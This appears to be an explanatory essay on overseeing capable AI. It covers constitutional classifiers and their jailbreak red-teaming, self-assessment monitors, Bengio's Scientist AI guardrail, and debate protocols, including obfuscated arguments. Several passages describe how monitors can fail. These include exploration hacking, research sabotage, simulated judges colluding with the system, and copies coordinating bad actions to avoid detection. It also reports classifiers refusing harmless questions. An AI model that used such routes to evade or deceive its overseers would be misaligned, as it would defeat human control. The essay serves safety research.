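Most of what an AI system produces comes with no proof, so an overseer needs another way to judge it. One option is a classifier, which sorts things into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have the narrow task of stopping its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

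*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version was trained. People write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training then writes examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Automated steps translate and paraphrase these, add known jailbreaking techniques and mix in ordinary harmless material. A smaller language model learns from the examples to tell permitted content from forbidden content. If the developers want to forbid something new, they change the rules and generate new examples.

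In that first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read Claude's answer as Claude produced it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. With the classifiers, Claude refused over 95% of the test attacks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

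Sharma and colleagues also offered 405 people up to $15,000 to break an earlier, stricter version. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report at first looked like a success, but the classifier had flagged the text and the system around it had kept sending more for a short while, so an overseer's correct judgement also depends on other software acting in time. A later public challenge did produce one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

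The first version judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss an exchange that was harmful only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. To reduce computation, it then used a small classifier to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final design, the first screen is a linear probe, which multiplies thousands of the guarded model's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes those numbers as it writes.

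The testers had to extract answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.67 |
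| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | under 0.025 |

The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the decision gives 55% weight to the probe and 45% to a separate classifier, as United Nations University explains. In a month on live traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

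The final system's savings in computation are clearer than its gain in security. If it had been no better than the first version, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme, working hard and using automated tools, found some for the version with two classifiers and no probe.

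For this task, premise 2 looks false. The probe is about as simple as an overseer can be, and it helps guard a far more capable model. The classifiers are also fairly easy to control, because people wrote the rules, can test the classifiers on thousands of known cases, and use them only to score text.

The results are much weaker evidence about a model that is itself working against its developers. The attackers in these tests were people, and Claude was not trying to deceive the classifiers. The probe relies on patterns inside the guarded model that accompany harmful content. If training or the model's own efforts changed those patterns, the probe could fail without warning. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could extend the method to misaligned models. But developers know a good deal about what a dangerous chemistry answer contains, and much less about what a superhuman system's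 plan to escape control would contain.

Strict classifiers also get in the way of harmless work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that moved suspicious conversations to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), but an immunologist soon reported setting them off with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also set them off. Falling back to a weaker model is a sensible way to handle requests the overseer cannot clear, since users still get an answer. But users can't report an overseer's mistakes if they don't know it has intervened, and Anthropic had also planned to quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing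 rival AI models. After an outcry, it agreed to tell users whenever it applied this safeguard.

Anthropic has also tried an overseer as complex as the system it oversees, by having the model check itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with another AI system, which may itself have missed some harmful conversations. The method improves as the model does and costs little, and since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But it depends entirely on the model reporting honestly, so although it can catch dishonest users, it cannot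 be the main check on a dishonest model.

Developers are now combining many such tools. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, warn that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Even if each classifier is simple enough to test thoroughly, the combination of classifiers, fallbacks and reviewing models might be too complicated for anyone to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

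### An overseer without goals

Proof checkers and classifiers are easy to control because they do little. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks the hardest oversight will need more capable systems. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He therefore accepts premise 2, but he rejects premise 3 because he thinks people can control a very capable system if it has no goals of its own.

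*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part would come up with theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. To do this well, it would have to understand deception without needing to be deceptive, just as a criminologist can predict what burglars will do without wanting to steal.

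Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two sources, imitating people and being rewarded for results. To avoid imitation, Scientist AI would treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim. If someone writes on a forum that a vaccine is dangerous, the system would learn that the person wrote this and separately estimate whether it is true. To avoid reward for results, the system would train on a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers would not be used to train it. It would keep no memory between questions. People could also ask it what would happen in an imaginary world where nobody saw its answer, so that it had no reason to consider its own influence.

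Bengio and colleagues also expect training to favour theories without hidden agendas. The method halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit of length, so a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start. But the system would also use a large neural network to draw conclusions from the theories, and the penalty might not stop that network from picking up goals of its own. They say this threat needs more research.

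Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the argument mathematical in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit. The guardrail divides the odds of harm if the system answers by the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of that ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 with silence and 1 in 1,000 with the answer. The ratio is about ten and its logarithm about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer.

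Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

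Those figures are only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. The inequality is true almost by definition, so the case depends on the reasons for thinking that *C* and *R* are small. The paper argues that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in many related answers, and that few predictors would make such coordinated mistakes by chance. If a harmful plan had to get past forty checks, and each check failed independently one time in ten, the chance of success would be one in 10⁴⁰. But a common cause, such as a blind spot about one kind of software flaw, could make all forty checks fail together. The paper responds that training doesn't reward useful lies, so it has no particular tendency to find predictors with harmful patterns of error. This is plausible, but only experiments can show how well it holds for a real network.

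One objection is that a system that only answers questions can still change the world, because people act on its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. If a reassuring forecast would also have come true, an honest predictor could have given either one, which gives it power over whether the bank fails. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast, and separate code that people can inspect chooses one according to written rules. Somebody still has to write those rules well, so the specification problem remains.

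Another objection is that the system's answers may not match what it has worked out internally. Researchers call getting a system to report this faithfully "eliciting latent knowledge". In the 2026 design, the predictor has to reason through statements in ordinary language and give each a probability, so an explanation that doesn't support the conclusion lowers its accuracy in training. Bengio and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution, since some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

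The theorem's biggest gap for oversight is that it does not cover adversarial questions or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a system reads. A guardrail has to read what its target writes, and a dangerous target has strong reason to mislead it. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or hazards that the training data give no hint of. It implies that the overseer is unlikely to turn against people, which is what the inheritance argument requires. But an overseer must also be hard to fool, and whether a hostile system could fool it is still an open question.

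A safe predictor could also become an unsafe agent. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that this would happen if someone fed the system's answers and new observations back into its next question, so people would have to control whoever had access to it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". This is one reason LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, has recruited a prominent board.

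LawZero's progress in 2026 was mostly in theory and fundraising. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the mathematical safety case and proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The paper sets out requirements for turning raw text into labelled claims, but not a finished method. In September, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the two countries' governments backed LawZero with C$300 million to pay for more researchers and computing power. Its immediate goal, according to The Logic, is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. In November 2026, LawZero's research page still described guardrails as something it expected Scientist AI to provide.

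## Can a weak judge learn the truth from two strong AI systems that argue against each other?

Debate gives two highly capable systems opposite goals, whereas Bengio hopes to make a highly capable overseer safe by giving it no goals. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes to a weaker judge, so neither has to be trustworthy. If debate works, premise 4 of the inheritance argument is false, because people could keep one system in check with another that they do not control.

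### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. A debate has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
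5. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses.

Developers would train a system by having it debate copies of itself, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, people could ask the system questions without holding a debate each time, relying on the habits it had formed.

Suppose someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge might choose Bali at first because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge might switch to Alaska. The second replies that an express passport service takes two weeks. The judge needs both facts about the passport to choose well.

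A full comparison of the two places would also cover beaches, prices and many other things, but the debate follows one line of argument, because each system raises the point it expects to weaken the other's case most. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible games, but a single game between two very strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a beginner can see who won by counting the score.

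The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that experiments must test for each kind of question. If the claim is true, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since its rival would expose a lie.

If developers rewarded both systems whenever both appeared honest, the two could earn the reward by telling the same consistent lie, because developers have no independent test of honesty. The zero-sum reward removes this incentive, although the systems might still find other ways to cooperate. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum reward without formally analysing the game, and analyses it for superintelligent debaters.

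### Finding one false entry in a long list

An auditor wants the total of eight payments but has time to look up only one of them. The payments are 12, 7, 30, 4, 15, 9, 21 and 2, which add up to 100. One AI system, the claimant, says the total is 110. Another, the challenger, disputes this. The claimant must then give a total for each half of the list, and the auditor checks that the two totals add up to 110. The challenger picks the half whose total it says is wrong, and the claimant has to split that half in the same way.

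| Round | Payments in dispute | Claimed total | Claimed halves | True halves | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 110 | 53 and 57 | 53 and 47 | payments 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 57 | 24 and 33 | 24 and 23 | payments 7 and 8 |
| 3 | 7 and 8 | 33 | 31 and 2 | 21 and 2 | payment 7 |

The auditor looks up payment 7, finds 21 where the claimant said 31, and rules against the claimant.

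Two true figures cannot add up to a false total, so a claimant that starts with a false total must give at least one false figure in every round. If it spreads the error over both halves, the challenger can pursue either one. If the total is right, an honest claimant gives true figures throughout and wins whichever half the challenger picks.

Each round halves the disputed part of the list, so a list of eight payments takes three rounds. A list of 1,048,576 takes 20, and a list of about a billion takes 30. For the million-payment list, the auditor does 20 additions and looks up one payment. Without a challenger, the auditor would have to look up every payment to be sure. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers up to a limit, where the judge finishes by testing whether a single number is prime.

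The procedure works only if the judge can see the last entry. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge can't see the coin. The challenger also has to add up the list to find out which half is wrong, which a computer can do easily. If it could only guess, it would reach a single false entry in a list of 1,048,576 payments about once in a million debates.

### What an opponent adds

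Computer scientists classify questions by how quickly the work of answering them grows with the question's length. A computer answers a kind of question in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth is much faster, because adding one symbol to a question can double the work.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a set of parcels will fit into ten vans. Finding a way to load the vans may be very hard, but anyone with a loading plan can quickly check that it works.

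PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a Go-like game with a limited number of turns. Winning one game doesn't prove that the player can force a win, since the opponent may have played badly, and a proof would have to cover every possible reply. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

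A judge who receives arguments from a single AI system can settle NP questions, because the system supplies the proof and the judge checks it. With two systems, the judge can settle the Go question by letting them play. The first player can force a win exactly when

there is a move *x*₁ such that, for every reply *x*₂, there is a move *x*₃ such that ... the final position is a win.

One debater chooses *x*₁, *x*₃ and so on, trying to make the last part true, and the other chooses *x*₂, *x*₄ and so on, trying to make it false. The judge only has to check that they followed the rules and who won. Every PSPACE question can be put in this form, so Irving and colleagues conclude that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer in a polynomial number of turns if both debaters play optimally.

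So in principle a judge can be vastly weaker than the systems it judges and still learn the truth from them. This is a serious reply to the dilemma version of the inheritance argument, in which a weak overseer always misses what a strong system hides.

However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the designer can choose a suitable judge for each problem. Human judges can't be tailored to a problem in this way. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

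### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics questions between human debaters in front of human judges. Some dishonest tactics had remedies. For example, a debater could use a vague term early on and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. Cross-examination counters this by saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and letting its opponent question the copy. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterwards, so it cannot fit its answer to the later argument.

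Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for false conclusions in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that people made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest claimant says that the number has no factors, and supports this by saying that there are none below some number X and none above it. The challenger knows that one of these statements is false, but it would have to find a factor to say which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The claimant can keep splitting the range this way, and the challenger can only guess.

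Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that looking for factors is a suspicious way to argue. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they saw no way to tell it from an honest one.

A debater can pick a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest person would say, that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and that has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, by picking another claim to support it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

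Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and collapses if any of them is false. If each step independently has a 99.99% chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being sound. If each has a 99.9% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. A judge looking at a single step would need to tell 99.99% confidence from 99.9% to know whether to believe the conclusion, and in practice people can't do this. Barnes and Christiano say that their judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, which they consider probably unreasonable.

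No simple rule for the judge solves the problem. If the claimant wins whenever the challenger cannot point to the flaw, a dishonest claimant can win with an obfuscated argument. If the challenger can win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest challenger can defeat any long and delicate argument, including a correct one.

Obfuscation undermines the PSPACE result for real systems because the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can trust roughly the answers that the debater could verify with its own resources. These answers correspond to the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has to be right only with high probability.

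Experts know many things that they can't justify with an argument a layperson could check line by line. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of similar rashes, for example, may be rightly confident about a new one without being able to write out such an argument. An AI system that has learned from enormous amounts of data probably has a great deal of this kind of knowledge.

### Writing out every step

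One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the claimant write out every step of its argument in a form that a person could check (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). The challenger reads it all and names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If a system drafts a contract with 5,000 clauses and justifies each of them, the human judge might read only one clause and its justification.

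The method is called doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The method avoids obfuscation because a challenger that can check any single step can check them all.

Human judgements also vary, and the 2023 paper allows for this. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in that study's method. If the opposing system objects, a group of people looks at the study. The first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

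The number of human judgements needed depends on a quantity *K*, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to human opinion. If a one-point change in the probability of every judgement can move the probability of the final answer by at most five points, *K* is 5. The number of judgements grows with the square of *K* and does not depend on the argument's length, but it can still be huge. Even when *K* is 1, the published procedure has the judge collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step. Theorists seldom try to make such numbers small, so real debates might need far fewer.

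The bigger drawback is that somebody has to write the full argument. For a large change to a piece of software, the claimant would have to explain how and why every line works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Debate was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the dispute step by step but changes the challenger's job. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. It picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the end, a person judges one small claim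 directly.

The rewards depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. In each round, the estimator's new probabilities imply some probability for the claim under discussion. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the new probabilities. The stakes grow every round, so an estimator that avoids a penalty for false probabilities early on still loses overall when they prove inconsistent later.

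Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator treats each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, so each is 90% likely to be true while the main claim is certainly false. The prover picks a subclaim to attack, but that subclaim is probably true, so the 90% estimate is only ten points off. If the prover repeats the trick a level down, the error is about one point. Since the prover's reward is proportional to the error, obfuscation earns it very little.

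Software review already works somewhat like this. A reviewer who cannot find a bug may still have a good idea of where bugs are likely, and can ask the programmer for tests there. A programmer who has hidden a mistake so well that he cannot find it himself will have trouble showing that the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable.

This also makes the estimator powerful against honest provers, because it can cast a little doubt on everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability assumption. An argument is *ρ*-stable (*ρ* is the Greek letter rho) if, for every small probability ε, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × ε chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrongly judged.

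Their example is whether most published studies show that a drug works. If two-thirds of the studies are favourable, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the favourable ones, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a *ρ* of 1,000. Redundancy makes an argument more stable. If a bridge stands only when all 400 of its joints hold, the argument for its safety has a *ρ* of 400. If it can lose any ten joints and still stand, *ρ* falls to about 36.

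Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a set minimum reward on average, whatever the estimator does, if its argument is stable and it can answer all its own subclaims. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can keep the prover's average reward below that minimum, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated. Instability therefore makes the method less useful, because the judge will reject some true claims, but not less safe.

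An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. Under the corrected theorem, the computing power the estimator needs includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and over ten billion for ten, so provers have to break claims into very few parts at a time.

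The theorem also guarantees only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly comparing its guesses with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions where debate would be useful. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. In the theorem, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it, so the paper recommends training the estimator for several rounds for every round of training the prover.

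Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. This division is sensible, but some important questions might fit neither method. For instance, an argument that a large computer network is secure might depend on every one of the network's thousands of settings and yet be impossible to state as a theorem.

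### What better rules can and cannot do

Work in 2026 strengthened the guarantees and showed their limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. After the claimant breaks its claim into subclaims, the challenger may either dispute one of them or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. If that objection is correct, the claimant loses.

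Suppose the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error, even if it doesn't know which claims are false. If the claimant instead says that 50 papers support the conclusion, only one of those claims has to be false, and the challenger objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

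Debate can greatly reduce the amount of checking. With 99 papers, if each paper's reliability depends on 99 further claims and each of those on 99 more, a complete check would cover 970,299 final claims. A challenger who picks claims at random would reach a false one in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so about 300 debates would expose the claimant with 99% probability.

Honesty is also a more reliable strategy under these rules than under the 2025 version. The earlier guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does. Under the new rules, for every individual question, an honest claimant with a true claim can win whatever the challenger does, and a challenger that follows the prescribed method will almost always catch a false claim if the debate is repeated often enough. Li and colleagues expect this to make training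 more stable.

The number of debates needed is roughly *ρ* to the power of the number of levels in the argument. In the payment list, splitting each total into two halves gives a *ρ* of 2, and a million payments take 20 rounds, so a challenger unable to add would need about a million debates to expose one false entry. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements without assuming anything about how people reach them. A substantial improvement would therefore have to come from debaters that can locate flaws or from something that designers know about human judgement.

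*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. If a computer circuit with about a billion simple components could answer the question, 33 bits are enough. The amount of reading is therefore unlikely to be what limits the judge, provided that the debaters choose well what to show.

A weak judge may sometimes need only one AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes ways for a single untrusted system to prove its answers to a much weaker checker, even when the answers depend on human judgement. Li and colleagues explain that this works if the conclusion survives errors in a small share of the judgements, which is again a kind of stability, or if the judgements have a particular algebraic structure. Human opinions seem unlikely to have that structure.

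### What must hold outside the game

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect proofs about debate games to the question of whether a system is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns a somewhat superhuman AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

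Their case depends on four claims:

1. Training has made the debaters play close to the best they can.
2. When they do, their answers are nearly always correct.
3. The share of wrong answers stays low once the system is in use.
4. A few wrong answers cannot cause a disaster.

The main threat to claim 1 is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might know an excellent objection to some type of false claim but never raise it. Its opponent would keep winning with such claims, and the scores would look like those of an evenly matched game. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep the prover fixed, train the estimator further and see whether the prover's reward falls. If it hardly falls, that is some evidence that the estimator had no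 better strategies left, but the test would miss an estimator that kept holding back.

Training could also go wrong without any scheming. Irving and colleagues imagined that both debaters might become honest, get out of practice at exposing lies, and then lose to a debater that started lying again. Programs that learn games by playing against themselves sometimes cycle through strategies like this, though good training methods have often avoided it.

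For claim 2, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an infeasible procedure that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about every endpoint. Debate is reliable if it gives the same answers as that procedure and the procedure is reliable. The protocol theorems concern the first condition and do not show that the procedure itself would find the truth.

Debate could fail if the human judges share a bias. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training. Systematic errors won't, because the debaters gain by learning which false claims people tend to accept. Irving and colleagues had already worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. They suggested choosing better judges, taking majority votes and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Developers can measure some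 of these errors on questions with known answers, but people may be biased in other ways on questions that nobody can check. Experiments on whether debate helps judges have so far had mixed results.

Debaters could also exploit the fact that the judge sees only the end of one line of argument. A prover might use "safe" in different senses in different subclaims, each of which could be true by itself. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later design will combine the two.

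Claim 3 relies on continuing the debates and the training while the system is in use. Claim 4 depends on how many bad actions the system takes and how many it would need to sabotage the research without getting caught. If 1% of its 2,000 actions in a session are bad, that makes about 20 bad actions, which is tolerable if sabotage would take 200 and disastrous if it would take five. The count is reassuring only if the system can't save up its bad actions for one session or coordinate them across several. Resetting the data centre is meant to make this harder, but copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

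The argument therefore fails for any system that could do great harm with a single action. Buhl and colleagues accept that this probably includes the most dangerous superhuman systems. They see the sealed research system as a way to get help making those later systems safe. They write that their own case "is not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. This applies only partly to the debate sketch, which is mainly about how to train the system and continues the checks during use. But the sketch starts from a list of three threats (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape), and a fuller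 study of hazards might well add others.

### What people still have to control

Debate is meant for cases where people can't control either debater by themselves, but they still have to control the rules, the rewards and the final judgement. The theorems support this part of the reply to the inheritance argument because they don't assume that either debater wants to be honest. A prover that aims only to win does best by giving correct answers, as long as its rival is good enough and the questions have suitable arguments.

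The 2025 rules could also give people some warning of failure. If the prover gives correct answers with stable arguments, its average reward should reach a known minimum, so developers could infer from a lower average that training had not succeeded. But a dishonest prover could also reach the minimum if the estimator were weak or deliberately lazy. People don't need to examine either debater's motives, but they do need evidence that each one really tries to beat the other. Getting that evidence from a system that may be hiding its abilities is a large part of the original control problem.

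Honest answers are also only part of what people want from an AI system. Training may make a debater answer truthfully when asked whether a piece of research contains false claims. But an agent that does the research makes thousands of small decisions, and a series of them could be harmful without any false statement. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

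The control problem can also return through the judge. Training takes far more debates than people have time to read, so developers would train another AI system to imitate human judges. Buhl and colleagues warn that this simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps by colluding with the system in training. The inheritance argument applies in full here, because people have to control the simulated judge too. Irving and colleagues argued that the simulated judge need not be as capable as the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If so, developers can test it by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates.

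## Has debate helped judges in experiments?

The theorems about debate assume that people can judge one small claim correctly and that the debaters play well. Since 2018, researchers have tested debate with real judges, almost always on questions with known answers so that they can count the judges' mistakes. Debate has usually helped judges who can't see something the debaters can, such as a story or a picture. When judges can see everything the debaters can, it has helped in some experiments and not in others, depending largely on how good the critic and the judge are.

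### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs saw the whole picture. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

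The liar had to name its false digit before the game began. When it could instead change its claim during the game and win if the judge chose any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

Random pixels are a weak comparison, because a single helpful program that chose its pixels well would also beat them. Most later experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system or person argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is similar to how people use AI assistants now, since one system gives an answer and no opponent challenges it.

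*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) reran the picture game with this comparison. The judge saw four of a picture's 36 squares. The consultant chose both the label and the squares, aiming only to get a high score from the judge. As it searched harder for persuasive squares, its labels became less accurate on all six sets of pictures, by 3.1% to 22.8%. Accuracy under debate held steady, but it was never more than 2.9% better than with a consultant that showed random squares. Having an opponent therefore seems mainly to have stopped a debater from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

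The experimenters also trained judges on the games to teach them how the programs picked evidence. In one version with handwritten digits, the consultancy judge reached 95.8% accuracy and the best debate judge 92.3%. A judge who knows how the consultant picks evidence may have little need for an opponent. However, this training used the correct labels, which people would not have for the questions that matter most.

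### Hidden stories

Most experiments with text have used long stories that the judge has not read in full. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not help human judges choose the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, and judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

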